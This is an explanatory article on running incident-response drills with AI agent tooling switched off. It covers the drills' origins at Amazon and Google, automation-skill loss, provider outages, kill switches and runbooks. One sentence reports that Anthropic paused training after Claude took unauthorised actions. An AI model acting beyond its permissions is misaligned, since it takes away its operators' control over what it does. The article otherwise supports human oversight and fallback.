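# Game days without AI: testing whether people can still respond when agent tooling is switched off

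## What is a game day, and why switch off AI tools on purpose?

A game day is a planned exercise in which an organisation introduces a real or simulated failure to see how its systems and people respond. Companies that run large websites developed the practice, borrowing from fire services and airlines, which had drilled their staff for decades. In a game day without AI, responders must also work without the AI systems they normally use. In 2026 those systems, known as agent tooling, do much of the work in many incidents (unplanned failures that need an organised response). They sort alerts, search logs, propose repairs and sometimes apply them. Switching them off on purpose lets an organisation find out, at a time it chooses, whether people can still do that work.

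The purpose of a game day is for the team to do what it would do in a real event, according to *REL12-BP05 Conduct game days regularly*, guidance that Amazon Web Services (AWS) publishes for its cloud customers. Many exercises don't go that far. Emergency managers mainly distinguish exercises in which people discuss a response from those in which they carry it out. *Exercise Descriptions*, from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), puts tabletop exercises in the first group. A facilitator presents a hypothetical emergency and the players discuss how they would handle it, sometimes while scripted messages change the scenario. The second group ranges from a drill of one function in one organisation to a full-scale exercise in which several agencies send people and equipment to a site. For software teams, the distinction between discussing and acting matters more than the size of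 the exercise. An engineer at a tabletop can say "I'd check the database logs" and the discussion moves on. In a live drill, where participants carry out the actions in a test environment or in production (the systems that serve real customers), the same engineer has to log in, find the logs and write the query, and may get stuck at any of these steps.

### Origins

Jesse Robbins, who had trained as a firefighter, started the GameDay exercises at Amazon in the early 2000s. Staff knew months ahead that an exercise was coming, but not when or at which data centre. Then Robbins's team cut the power to a real facility. USENIX's *GameDay*, a report of a talk Robbins later gave, defines the exercise as large-scale fault injection (deliberately causing failures) across critical systems.

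Google's version dates from 2006. According to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*, the company's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, founded the Disaster Recovery Testing programme (DiRT) and began with role-playing exercises. It later grew into a company-wide event lasting several days. Kripa Krishnan, who ran it, explains in *Weathering the Unexpected* that DiRT broke live systems and barred key staff, area experts and leaders from helping. It caused some accidental outages and lost some revenue, but it also revealed problems that discussion would probably have missed. For example, Google had a documented plan for emergency communications, but in the first exercise only one person found it and joined the right conference call. In the next exercise more than 100 people found it, but the conference line could hold only 40.

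The closest precedent for a drill without AI is a drill that bars the experts. Google did this to learn what only those people could do. A company whose agents now do most of the diagnosing can remove the agents for the same reason.

*The Antifragile Organization* describes a different approach at Netflix, where a program called Chaos Monkey picks virtual servers at random every hour and shuts them down while they are serving customers. Netflix's engineers wanted failure to be a non-event rather than a fire drill, and most service owners never turned on the email notice. This is an excellent test of software, but when it goes well nobody has to respond, so the engineers learn little about whether anybody could. A drill without AI also tests the people, as the exercises at Amazon and Google did.

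### What an agent does with an alert

*How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, 2026) follows one simulated outage from the first alert to the final report. An engineer is paged at 11:00 and opens Gemini CLI, an AI agent that works from the command line. The agent fetches the incident details, looks for measurements that moved together, scans the logs for anomalies and recommends restarting the affected job. The engineer approves the restart, but it fails. The agent then notices that no other job in the cluster is failing, which suggests that the fault is in the job's own code or configuration rather than the infrastructure. The engineer tells the agent which source code folder to look in, and in under two minutes it finds a logic error in a recent configuration change. The agent writes a fix at the engineer's request. The engineer reviews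 and submits the fix, an automated rollout applies it, and the agent drafts the incident report and files the follow-up tasks.

The engineer made several decisions here but did almost none of the diagnosis. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas point to the failed restart as the moment when an operator without AI would lose time opening dashboards and searching logs by hand. A drill without AI makes people do that work themselves.

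Elsewhere, the agent starts work before any person is awake. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning at Kiro, an AWS coding product. The agent posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later that ruled out the rival explanations and recommended a next step. The engineer on call read it and typed one sentence. Almost all of the agent's tool calls (96.9%) only read data, and the engineer decides what happens next.

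How much further an agent may go depends on the permissions its owners give it. *AI in SRE* (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues) describes Google's scale, which runs from level 0, where people do everything except routine monitoring, to level 4, where the system manages an incident to its end. Google's AI Operator, the first responder to many of the company's alerts, works at level 2 for critical operations, where it proposes a repair and waits for a person to accept it, and at level 3 for minor incidents, where it carries out the repair itself. Some smaller companies have gone further. *Introducing Devin Oncall* (Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), Cognition's launch announcement for an agent it sells, reports that the agent handled half of all incidents at the investment platform AngelList from start to finish. It also quotes the chief technology officer of another customer, Reducto,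 as saying, "For the most part, we don't have engineers get paged anymore."

These agents still have weaknesses. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, described AI as superhuman at reading logs but still prone to mistaking correlation for causation. Agents are improving quickly. Cognition's agent now finds and fixes all 17 faults in SREGym-Lite, a benchmark that uses live test systems, while the previous generation of models managed 50 to 60%. Rachleff and colleagues concede that agents still tend to stop at the first plausible cause in real production systems. Cognition runs a second agent to challenge the first agent.

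### Bainbridge's argument

The reason for practising without AI tools is much older than the tools. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, set it out for process plants and aircraft cockpits in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can and leave operators the tasks "which the designer cannot think how to automate". The leftover tasks, which nobody designed as a job, are watching the automatic system and taking over when something goes wrong, and Bainbridge thought people were badly placed to do either.

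Physical skills fade without use, so a once-experienced operator who has spent years watching an automated process may be inexperienced when they have to take over. Such an operator overcorrects, and then cannot tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy adjustment a minute earlier. Taking over also calls for more skill than usual, because people do it when something is wrong. Knowledge fades too, because people retrieve most easily what they use often. They learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, which a classroom cannot replace. Bainbridge noted a worry that the first generation of automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later operators could not be expected to have those skills.

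Whoever takes over also needs to know what is happening at that moment. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over suddenly doesn't have that time. When Google's AI Operator hands an unresolved incident to an engineer, it partly makes up for this by posting a summary of its investigation. An agent that goes down partway through an incident may leave no summary.

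Experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training people. She recommended a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. At one plant she knew of, operators had found their own remedy, switching the process to manual on night shifts when management was absent. Because nobody can simulate an unknown fault, she thought training should teach general strategies rather than fixed responses. She also warned against artificially making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. A drill should avoid that problem if everyone knows it is a drill.

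Bainbridge based her argument on other people's studies of plant operators, and how much skill people lose has to be measured. Her argument has nonetheless become the standard one in software. In *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, Kalache (2026), a former LinkedIn reliability engineer, points out that responders safely learn how their systems fail by handling routine incidents. In *AI Coded It, AI Shipped It, Who Owns It?*, written for the alerting company PagerDuty, Bird (2026) asks engineers, "What can you fly manually?" InfoQ's *AI Is Transforming Incident Response* reports the same idea as the "Leftover Principle". Their agreement should not count for too much, since they restate one argument rather than report separate findings.

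### Chapman's exercise

Brent Chapman, an incident-management consultant, applied the argument to AI operations tools in June 2026 on the site of his consultancy, Great Circle. He writes that engineers used to learn about a system by deploying, tuning and repairing it. When AI takes over that work, they lose the knowledge within months, whereas aviation had decades to notice the problem. An engineer who knew the deployment pipeline intimately in January may be relying on a six-month-old understanding of it by July. Chapman adds that this happens even at companies that use no AI during incidents, because the loss happens earlier, in everyday work.

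Some of the lost knowledge now accumulates in the tools. *SuperDRI*, by Zhu, Cahoon and colleagues, describes a Microsoft agent for database failures that used over 1,300 past incidents to build a map of problems and diagnostic steps with more than 10,000 nodes. Much of this knowledge was previously in scattered documents and in the heads of senior engineers. A team that loses such an agent could lose a good part of its knowledge of failures as well as the agent's help.

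Chapman wants companies to keep using these tools but to treat them as "useful but not required", so that losing them is an inconvenience rather than a crisis. To test whether a team could manage without them, he proposes a tabletop exercise in which the AI operations tools are down and the team has to investigate a production problem manually. The exercise takes little effort and should quickly show who still understands the system. Because the team only talks through the problem, it can't show whether those people still have working logins or can write a log query quickly.

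Bainbridge's operator gets the rare case that the automation cannot solve, whereas in Chapman's scenario the tools themselves are down and people get every case, including the routine ones that an agent would have cleared before anyone woke up. Better agents make the unsolvable cases rarer, but they also make an agent outage worse, because more work falls to people who have had less practice at it. Progress on benchmarks like SREGym-Lite therefore does not weaken this part of the case for the drill.

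Papapanagiotou and colleagues at Google take the opposite view. They write that trying to "artificially preserve unscalable manual intervention skills" is counterproductive, and that engineers should move on to designing the limits within which agents work. They have a point about scale, because if agents help write four times as much software, nobody can plan to run all of it by hand. But their own design hands an incident to a person whenever AI Operator cannot find the cause, and it lets engineers halt every agent action during "catastrophic, complex outages", which leaves people to deal with the outage. Their argument is much stronger against keeping every old skill alive than against finding out which ones the company still depends on.

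### Three different questions

A drill without AI can test whether the tools can be switched off. Google's engineers have what Papapanagiotou and colleagues call a "Red Button", which pauses agent actions in progress, blocks new ones, or withdraws the agents' permission to act alone across the whole company. Pressing it in a drill shows whether the agents stop, and what state they leave systems in if they stop halfway through a repair. Because this tests only the controls, a team could pass even if nobody on it knows how to restart a server.

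A game day also tests, separately, whether the work can go on without the agents. Alerts still arrive and somebody has to sort them, usually with the help of runbooks, the written instructions for each kind of incident. A team passes if it keeps up, even if it works more slowly, which fits Chapman's standard of inconvenience without crisis. Google's figures give a rough idea of the slowdown. In controlled comparisons, AI-generated hypotheses alone cut the average time to contain an incident by 10%, and Google's AI-built investigation dashboards cut it by about 44% for the incidents they cover. Those figures come from engineers who still had some practice at working unaided, so they may understate the slowdown for a team that has lost that practice.

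The hardest ability to test is handling a new incident while the tools are off. The organisers have to introduce a fault that the responders have not seen before, and the responders have to diagnose it from the raw evidence while routine alerts keep coming. This is the situation Bainbridge worried about, with the ordinary workload added. A team that switches its agents off on a quiet afternoon and clears the queue by hand tests the first two abilities but learns almost nothing about this one.

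## What can make AI tools unavailable?

Teams can lose their agents in several ways. The AI model's supplier may have an outage, or several suppliers may fail together. Somebody may shut the agents down because they are misbehaving or an attacker has compromised them. A supplier or a government may withdraw the service, or the team may run out of its usage allowance. These events differ in how much warning they give, how long they last and what still works, so one drill cannot test for all of them.

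### When one provider fails

Outages at a single provider happen often and usually end within hours. IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) records 1 hour and 18 minutes of errors across Anthropic's Claude models, although Anthropic announced a fix after 18 minutes. Two days later, according to IsAIDownNow's *ChatGPT problems on 25 November 2026* (2026), some users of OpenAI's ChatGPT had trouble for 4 hours and 24 minutes. The fault also affected the web version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Anthropic (2026) posted incidents on 10 of the 15 days to 26 August. On one of those 10 days, some users couldn't reach the status page either.

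Providers publish their availability as a percentage of the last 90 days, or 2,160 hours, so each tenth of a percentage point is a little over two hours. The September figures below come from Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*, which took them from the providers' status pages. The June figure comes from Anthropic. OpenAI's newest figures are undated but appear to be later than September's.

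| Service | Reading | Availability over 90 days | Hours lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | 10 June 2026 | 98.82% | 25.5 |
| claude.ai | 4 September 2026 | 99.4% | 13.0 |
| Claude API | 4 September 2026 | 99.5% | 10.8 |
| Claude Code | 4 September 2026 | 99.44% | 12.1 |
| ChatGPT | 4 September 2026 | 99.64% | 7.8 |
| ChatGPT | newest | 99.26% | 16.0 |
| OpenAI APIs | newest | 99.97% | 0.6 |
| Codex | newest | 99.94% | 1.3 |

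The rows for chat websites are usually the wrong ones for an operations team, because its agents mostly reach a model through an API, the interface that lets other software send requests, or through a coding agent such as Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code. The ChatGPT figure also looks worse than most users' experience. It seems to count all the time when any of ChatGPT's 16 components was failing, because it is lower than the figure for every one of them, including conversations, at 99.95%.

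Definitions can change the result far more than that. In October 2026, APIStatus.watch's *Is Claude down?* put Claude's availability over 90 days at 85.33%, which would mean 13 days of downtime. The tracker's list includes a fault on Anthropic's developer site that lasted more than six days but may not have affected many customers' agents. The tracker also found that a typical Claude incident lasted 1 hour and 11 minutes, which is probably a more useful figure for planning a drill.

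If a company's incidents were independent of API outages, an API with 99.5% availability would be down at the start of about one incident in 200, so a team might rarely get practice responding without it. But one failure can cause both. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for much of the web, had a failure in November 2025 that took down many sites for a few hours. Lawler reports in *Cloudflare explains Tuesday’s outage that temporarily took down ChatGPT* that the cause was a bad query in a system meant to limit bot traffic. A company whose website relied on Cloudflare could have had an incident that morning and been unable to ask ChatGPT about it.

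Real outages can also be intermittent, unlike a tool being switched off. On 23 July 2026 a network maintenance failure at one of OpenAI's infrastructure suppliers caused errors in ChatGPT, the API and Codex. Service began to recover after three and a half hours, but the supplier's automatic defences against traffic floods then disrupted it again. The incident lasted almost seven hours in total (OpenAI, 2026). Two days later, according to OpenAI, a single incompatible configuration update disrupted the same three products twice in one night. In either case, a responder might have gone back to using the agent and then lost it again.

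An outage can also cause people to lose work they have already done. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude API* (2026) records that on 29 September many users couldn't sign in or start a Claude Code session, and that Anthropic asked those still signed in not to sign out. The company later warned that some messages from the previous hour might not have been saved. In a realistic test of a provider outage, responders therefore lose the agent and its notes partway through an investigation and aren't told when the agent will return.

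### The outages of 3 September 2026

On Thursday 3 September 2026, Claude, ChatGPT and Grok (made by SpaceXAI, which many reports still call xAI) began failing within 90 minutes of one another. Walker (2026) noted that morning, in *Widespread AI outage underway*, that outages are common but that it was unusual for all three to go down at once. Times below are in UTC, four hours ahead of New York.

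| Service | Trouble began | Trouble ended | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, including its API and Claude Code | 13:23 | 16:16 | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 13:30 | 17:07 | An outage at its Memphis computing centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 | Fix in place 15:17, incident closed 16:55 | "A routing error" |

Claude Sonnet 5 had a separate, shorter fault. WIRED places it shortly after 16:00, while Notebookcheck gives 12:37 to 12:56.

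Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, calculated that all three services were affected at the same time for 93 minutes, from the start of OpenAI's trouble to the end of Anthropic's main incident. But OpenAI told WIRED that its fix was in place at 15:17, so the worst of the overlap may have lasted only 34 minutes. The outage could feel longer to customers. OpenAI's status page did not list the incident until 14:58, 15 minutes after the errors began, and until then a responder had to work out whether the fault was their own. Duke University's IT office, in its running notice *AI* (Duke OIT, 2026), did not confirm that OpenAI's services were back until 18:33.

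The Memphis explanation has attracted the most interest because SpaceXAI, which has a compute agreement with Anthropic, apologised to its "impacted compute partners" as well as to Grok's users. Claude and Grok began failing within seven minutes of each other, so a common cause is plausible. Anthropic has not confirmed one. It declined to comment to WIRED, and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reports that Anthropic's spokesperson named no outside supplier. A Memphis outage would not obviously explain ChatGPT's trouble, which started more than an hour later.

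Other coverage blamed a Microsoft Azure data-centre region in the eastern United States. Notebookcheck found no entry for that region in Azure's incident history for the day, and Ars Technica, as cited by CircleID, found no major incident at Azure, Amazon Web Services or Cloudflare. OpenAI later published a write-up of its incident, but nobody has confirmed a common cause for all three AI outages.

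The evidence that Google's Gemini failed too is weaker. Google announced no outage, and CircleID found none in the history Google publishes for its cloud services. Users did report slow and failed responses, and Downdetector, a site that collects such complaints, received around 500 about Gemini, compared with about 1,200 at the peak for Grok, 1,400 for Claude and more than 35,000 for ChatGPT. Gemini's lower number doesn't rule out a fault, since Claude's confirmed outage produced fewer than three times as many complaints. ChannelNews' *AI Outage* mentions similar complaints about Microsoft's Copilot, also without a confirmed common cause.

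To rehearse a day like this, organisers have to withhold every outside AI service, including the ones staff would open in a browser if the official tool stopped working.

### Shutdowns, withdrawals and usage limits

An organisation or its supplier may shut an agent down deliberately because it judges that leaving the agent running is more dangerous than stopping it. The sales-software company Salesloft did this with Drift, an AI chat agent it provided for other companies' websites. In August 2025 attackers used access tokens stolen from Drift to copy data from its customers' Salesforce accounts. Google's security researchers counted more than 700 organisations that might have been affected. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August, and on 5 September Salesloft took Drift offline, so the chat agent disappeared from customers' websites. Two days later Salesforce reconnected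 Salesloft's other products but left Drift disabled until further notice.

Drift talked to sales prospects, but an operations agent would raise the same problem with higher stakes, because it can often read logs and change live systems. Its owners would have to cancel its credentials, which may stop other software that shares them. They would also have to check what the agent had recently done while handling its alerts themselves. A drill for this event should include that extra checking. It also needs someone to decide to stop the agent, which assumes they have noticed that something is wrong.

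Misbehaviour by an AI model can also lead to a pause. Axios reported on 1 September 2026 that Anthropic had paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorised actions. A pause in training doesn't in itself stop customers from using existing tools, so the Drift case better shows how a shutdown would affect them.

Withdrawal usually comes with some notice and can last much longer. In June 2025 the coding tool Windsurf lost most of its direct access to Anthropic's Claude 3 models amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy it. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said Anthropic had given less than five days' notice. Windsurf bought what capacity it could from other companies and stopped offering Claude to free users unless they supplied their own API key. Full access returned about six weeks later, after Cognition bought Windsurf instead.

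Windsurf's customers had no part in the dispute, and a company that buys an incident agent could be in the same position if the agent's maker lost access to its model. The company could find another supplier in five days, but perhaps not also move the agent's instructions, permissions and connections and test them. People might postpone less urgent work during an hour's outage, but they can't do that for a six-week withdrawal. A longer test is more useful here, with a team working several ordinary shifts without the agent while the organisers watch the backlog.

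Usage limits can also cut off access during a large incident, when agents are reading far more logs than usual and several engineers are using them at once. Faults at the provider can make this more likely. On 6 March 2026, Codex used up customers' allowances faster than it should have for about six and a half hours, according to IsDown's *Issues with Increased Codex Usage Rate* (2026), and some people hit their limits early. OpenAI reported that on 2 June Codex wrongly rejected requests for over two hours with error 429, the standard code for too many requests. A responder who saw that error could have lost time asking a manager for a bigger allowance, which would not have helped. Organisers can imitate a limit by letting the agent work normally for the first part of a drill, then either cutting it off or allowing only a few more requests, so that the team has to choose how to use them.

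### Why a second provider is not enough

Access to a second provider is a good precaution against an ordinary outage, but both providers can be down at once. If ChatGPT and Claude failed independently, at the rates their websites showed in early September, they would be down together for 0.36% of 0.6% of the time, or just under three minutes in 90 days. On 3 September they were down together for between 34 and 93 minutes, which is at least as long as independent failures would be expected to overlap in three years. This doesn't prove that the failures were connected, because independent outages would also overlap for about half an hour every few years. But three minutes a quarter is not a safe figure to plan on, given how many suppliers the providers may share. Claude also had errors on the day of the Cloudflare failure in 2025, and Anthropic blamed them on an unnamed third-party vendor,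 according to IsDown's *Elevated errors on claude.ai* (2025).

Notebookcheck says it is close to impossible for customers to tell which service runs on whose infrastructure, so they may hold two subscriptions that depend on the same data centre without knowing it. CircleID adds that if a company's whole plan is to switch between a few outside providers, separate failures on the same morning leave it just as stuck as a shared one.

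Even when the second provider is working, somebody has to move the work to it. Ticong notes that software built for one provider's API switches automatically only if engineers have prepared it to, and that coding tools may stay down until somebody reroutes them. Ticong also suggests removing the main model from a workflow and seeing whether employees can finish the same task without asking for new access or rebuilding their prompts. This is worth doing, but it tests the switch between two AI systems, so an engineer can pass without reading any logs.

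A second provider may not help in a deliberate shutdown. If an attacker has stolen an agent's credentials, a different model using the same credentials is just as exposed. If the owners have withdrawn every agent's permission to act, as Google's Red Button allows, changing the model behind the agent does not restore that permission. Notebookcheck recommends a model that runs on the company's own hardware. Such a model would keep working through an outage, a supplier's withdrawal or an exhausted allowance, though at lower quality than the large cloud models. It would still have to stop if the owners stopped all their agents.

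A manual fallback, in which people do the work without AI, needs none of these services. It is slower, and in most outages a company would sensibly try the second provider first. To test the manual fallback, the organisers have to cut off access to the second provider too.

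## How is a drill without AI designed and run?

Organisers of a drill without AI first need a list of the work that agents do, and many companies don't have one. The software company incident.io claimed in an advert for its October 2026 webinar, *How do you respond when your AI tooling and models fail?*, that most teams haven't treated AI models as a dependency and have no runbook for losing one. The company sells incident-management tools, so it has an interest in the claim. An event notice from the law firm Holland & Knight, *AI Interrupted* (2026), also lists finding AI dependencies among the goals of a three-hour online tabletop exercise for companies in several sectors.

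Besides diagnosis, the list includes less visible jobs that agents do. Malesevic and Heiser's company blog post, *Where and how Google is deploying agentic AI to improve operations*, says that agents at Google summarise the chat during an incident, write handover notes for the next engineer, manage messages to customers and revise the runbooks. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe another Google system that intercepts each alert before a person sees it and spends about two minutes adding context. Anyone who plans to switch off a system like that needs to know whether the plain alert would still arrive.

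AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks*, guidance for companies that run agents, recommends ranking these processes by how much harm losing the agents would do, and dealing with the worst first. Some processes need no drill because the team already knows it couldn't cope. Google's DiRT exercises let a service "prefail" for this reason, as Krishnan explains in *Weathering the Unexpected*. The organisers left the service running and counted it as having failed, but a service had to take the test to pass.

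### AWS's guidance on emergency runbooks

A drill needs a manual fallback to test. For each important process, AWS recommends a break-glass runbook, which contains emergency instructions for doing the work when the agents have failed. It should include the conditions for starting manual work, the steps, the credentials people will need, the main and backup contacts, the expected completion time and the conditions for handing work back to the agents.

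AWS wants the starting conditions to be specific enough that nobody debates them under pressure. Its examples are an agent error rate above 50% for 15 minutes and complete unavailability for 5 minutes. Operators should get an automated alert showing which condition has occurred. These conditions detect an agent that has stopped working, but they might miss one that promptly gives wrong answers. A team could add a rule for that case, such as switching to manual work after engineers have rejected two of the agent's diagnoses in the same incident.

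According to AWS, the most common and most dangerous mistake is keeping the runbook in a system that fails along with the agents. It recommends storing the runbook somewhere that doesn't depend on the agents and keeping offline copies that on-call staff can reach. Another common mistake is having a procedure that only one or two people can carry out. To prevent this, AWS recommends cross-training, tabletop exercises and instructions that don't assume expertise.

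AWS suggests a tabletop exercise every quarter and a full drill outside production twice a year. The tabletop should reveal outdated references and missing steps, and the full drill should reveal what the tabletop missed. The results should go into the next version of the runbook.

An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Proving Human Fallback Before AI Runs the System*, calls a fallback fake if it exists mainly in slide decks and risk registers. It counts a fallback as real only if the organisation's leaders have watched a team keep the system within safety and quality limits without AI. By this standard, a company could write every document on AWS's list and still have a fake fallback, but completing AWS's full drills would teach it a good deal about whether the fallback works.

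### A claim that the drill could refute

The claim "We could manage without AI" is hard to refute because almost any result short of disaster fits it. FEMA's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), the US manual for emergency exercises, calls for objectives that are specific, measurable and time-limited. In its example, city staff must issue a public alert about a hazardous spill within 15 minutes of hearing about it.

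A hypothetical payments firm uses agents to sort alerts, search logs and propose repairs. It might claim that four engineers from the on-call rota can restore card payments within 60 minutes with all agents off. The claim specifies the people, the task and the time limit, so a recovery that took 61 minutes would refute it.

The organisers still have to define their terms. The clock could start when the fault begins, when the first alert arrives or when an engineer answers it. "Restored" could mean that one test payment goes through, or that 99% of payments succeed for ten minutes. A repair that charges some customers twice should presumably fail, however quick it is. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* recommends writing down in advance which fallback should start, how much loss of service is acceptable and how long recovery should take. AWS says that without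 these criteria the experiment produces only "an interesting demo". Organisers who set the criteria afterwards will be tempted to pick ones the team met.

### Removing the agents and introducing a fault

The organisers of a drill can remove the agents, introduce a fault for people to deal with, do both, or do neither. These four combinations give different information.

| | No deliberate fault | Deliberate fault |
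|---|---|---|
| **Agents on** | Ordinary work | How well people and agents handle this fault together |
| **Agents off** | Whether the agents stop, and whether people keep up with routine work | Whether people can handle this fault unaided |

If a team works without its agents and faces a deliberate fault for the first time on the same morning, and fails, nobody can be sure why. The fault may have been too hard for anyone, or the engineers may have spent the morning looking for a login that the agent used to handle. According to *Game Days for Agents* (2026), an engineer's blog post on tianpan.co, a game day that combines several kinds of failure hides which weakness caused which mistake. Teams can find and fix the simple problems first by running one shift with the agents off and no deliberate fault.

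A comparison run with the same fault and the agents on also helps show why a repair was slow or failed. Suppose the payments team takes 70 minutes without agents. If a similar team with agents takes 20, losing the agents probably explains most of the delay. If the second team takes 65, the fault itself is slow to repair, perhaps because a database takes 50 minutes to reload, and more practice at manual diagnosis would save little time. If neither team can repair the fault, the firm may be missing a backup that both would need.

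The same people can't do both runs with the same fault, because they would remember the answer. The organisers can use two teams, or two faults of similar difficulty, but then some of the difference between the runs will come from the teams or the faults. Papapanagiotou and colleagues credit Google's immense scale for the statistical rigour of its comparisons of response with and without AI help. One pair of runs at a smaller company could reveal a threefold difference, but it couldn't reliably detect the 10% improvement Google measured.

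A comparison that takes less work is to let the agent investigate the same fault with read-only access and show its answer only to the organisers. They can then compare how long the agent and the responders took to find the cause. This works if the organisers have hidden the agent from the responders, but not if they have cut off the model altogether.

The scenario should also specify how the agents became unavailable. FEMA recommends a script that lists each event, when it should happen and what the players are likely to do. FEMA also allows for extra prompts when the players do something else. For example, if the payments engineers can't write a log query after 20 minutes, an organiser could give them one, record that they failed that step, and then test whether they can make the repair.

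### Choosing the team and briefing it

The organisers should take the team from the normal rota. If they pick the best engineers, they'll learn only what those engineers can do, and those engineers may be on holiday during a real incident. Whoever wrote the runbook should probably not take part, because that person can fill its gaps from memory. Under FEMA's guidance, the people who plan an exercise normally don't play in it, since they know what will happen.

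For safety, players should know how to report a real emergency, who can stop the drill and which systems they mustn't touch. They also need a clear rule about what counts as AI, because a search engine may put an AI summary above its results and a code editor may complete a command unprompted. FEMA gives players the objectives and scope of an exercise but withholds the scenario. The payments engineers might therefore know the date and that the agents will be off, but not what will break.

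Organisers can also withhold the date. Google took down data-centre clusters and offices without notice in one of its later DiRT exercises. Advance notice makes a drill safer and easier to staff, but it also lets people prepare in ways a real outage would not.

### Four ways to take the tools away

| Method | What it tests | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Ask people not to use the tools | Whether people can do the work | Whether anyone can stop the agents, and which other systems need the model |
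| Switch off the AI features | The off switch, and work without those features | AI inside products that the switch doesn't control |
| Revoke the agents' credentials | The response to a compromised agent, and what else uses its credentials | Chatbots that staff open with their own accounts |
| Block network access to AI providers | Loss of AI services that the company reaches directly | AI that suppliers run on their own servers, and any model on the company's hardware |

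Asking people not to use the tools takes almost no effort and the organisers can reverse it immediately, so it suits a first drill. But the agents are still running, so the drill doesn't show what depends on them. People may also break the rule out of habit, for instance by reading a summary that the agent has posted in the incident channel.

Switching off features tests a control that the company may need in an emergency. tianpan.co raises the question of whether a kill switch also stops runs that have already begun. An agent could be halfway through moving traffic between data centres when somebody presses the switch. The organisers also need to check which activity the switch stops. Google's Red Button belongs to the system that carries out agents' actions, while a separate system does the reasoning. Judging by that design, an engineer could press the button and still receive the agent's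 diagnosis. That would be sensible in an emergency but would spoil a test of unaided diagnosis.

Revoking credentials is the right method for rehearsing a security shutdown. It is much easier if the agents have their own identities, as Google requires, because the organisers can then lock out an agent without locking out the engineer who set it up. SANS, a security-training organisation, asks companies how long they would need to replace every credential, human and non-human, and when they last did it "for real rather than on paper". It also suggests picking a service account at random and timing how long people take to find out what it has done in the last 90 days. This kind of drill could include both exercises. However, issuing new credentials may take much longer than turning a feature back on, which matters if a real incident interrupts the drill.

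Blocking network access is the closest of the four methods to a provider outage, and it cuts off tools that nobody remembered to list. But if the company uses hosted incident-management software, the supplier's servers probably call the model, and a block on the company's own network won't stop them. Staff can also reach a chatbot from a phone. A complete block doesn't reproduce an intermittent outage either.

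No single method covers everything, but the organisers can combine them. To simulate a provider outage, the payments firm could block the provider on its own network, turn off the AI features in its rented software and ask staff not to use their phones during the drill. Before the drill starts, somebody should try every tool on the list to make sure it is off.

### Stopping, observing and restoring

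The organisers should agree in advance what would make them stop the drill early. FEMA asks for a plan to pause, postpone or cancel an exercise if a real emergency interferes. A firm drilling in production would also stop if the fault spread beyond the systems it had chosen, or if more than an agreed number of customers lost service. Someone other than the responders should make the decision to stop, because responders may be too busy to notice the damage or too keen to finish.

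Google required a cross-functional technical team to review every DiRT test, and each test needed a plan for reversing it. Staff in a command centre monitored all the tests in progress and could reverse one or repair the damage. In a drill without AI, the reversal plan also has to cover bringing the agents back. The organisers should time this beforehand, because they can't rely on the agents to help if the drill goes wrong and restoring them takes two hours.

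FEMA separates the controllers, who run the scenario, from the evaluators, who watch and take notes, although one person may do both in a small exercise. The evaluators' notes matter more than usual in a drill without AI because an agent may normally write the incident record. With the agent off, the responders have to keep their own timeline, and the evaluators need a separate one to check it against. USENIX's *Using Staged World Exercises to Practice Effective Incident Response and Analysis Techniques* (2026) describes a March 2026 workshop where participants had chat transcripts, videos of the responders and analysts' notes from a staged incident. Recordings like these help because people often can't remember afterwards why they tried one thing before another. On Great Circle, Chapman advises testing whether people understand the system as well as whether they follow the process, so an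 evaluator might ask an engineer afterwards what they expected a command to do.

Restoring the agents is part of the test. People have changed the system by hand during the drill, so a returning agent may rely on outdated information. It could undo a manual repair or act on an alert that someone has already handled. One safe order is to let the agents read data first, then propose actions for approval, and act without approval only once their proposals match the actual state of the system.

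FEMA recommends a discussion with the players immediately after the exercise, a separate one for controllers and evaluators, and then a written report with an improvement plan. Krishnan writes that tests are almost worthless if nobody tries to fix the problems they reveal, and that reviewers should focus on the error rather than reprimand people. If engineers expect blame, they will hide the workarounds that the organisers most need to know about.

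### What to measure

The total time is the easiest result to record, but splitting it into three parts shows where the difficulty was. Detection lasts from the start of the fault until somebody recognises a problem, diagnosis lasts until somebody identifies the right cause, and restoration lasts until the service meets the agreed standard. The organisers of a drill know the cause because they introduced it, whereas in a real incident people may argue about it for weeks.

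Evaluators should also count errors, such as restarting the wrong server or making a repair based on a wrong diagnosis, because a team that guessed dangerously and still finished fast may have been lucky. They should also record how many alerts are still waiting at the end, how old the oldest is, and how long people take to clear the backlog. A team can restore payments on time by ignoring every other alert, and one of those alerts may be the start of the next incident.

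The last thing to record is help that breaks the drill's rules. Someone may call an engineer who is supposed to be unavailable, or ask a chatbot on their phone. In one DiRT exercise, a data centre on backup power had to buy a large amount of diesel without the usual approvers at headquarters. The staff didn't know where to find the company's emergency spending procedure, so they turned to an employee who offered to put the six-figure bill on a personal credit card. An evaluator who recorded only whether the site got its fuel would have missed this.

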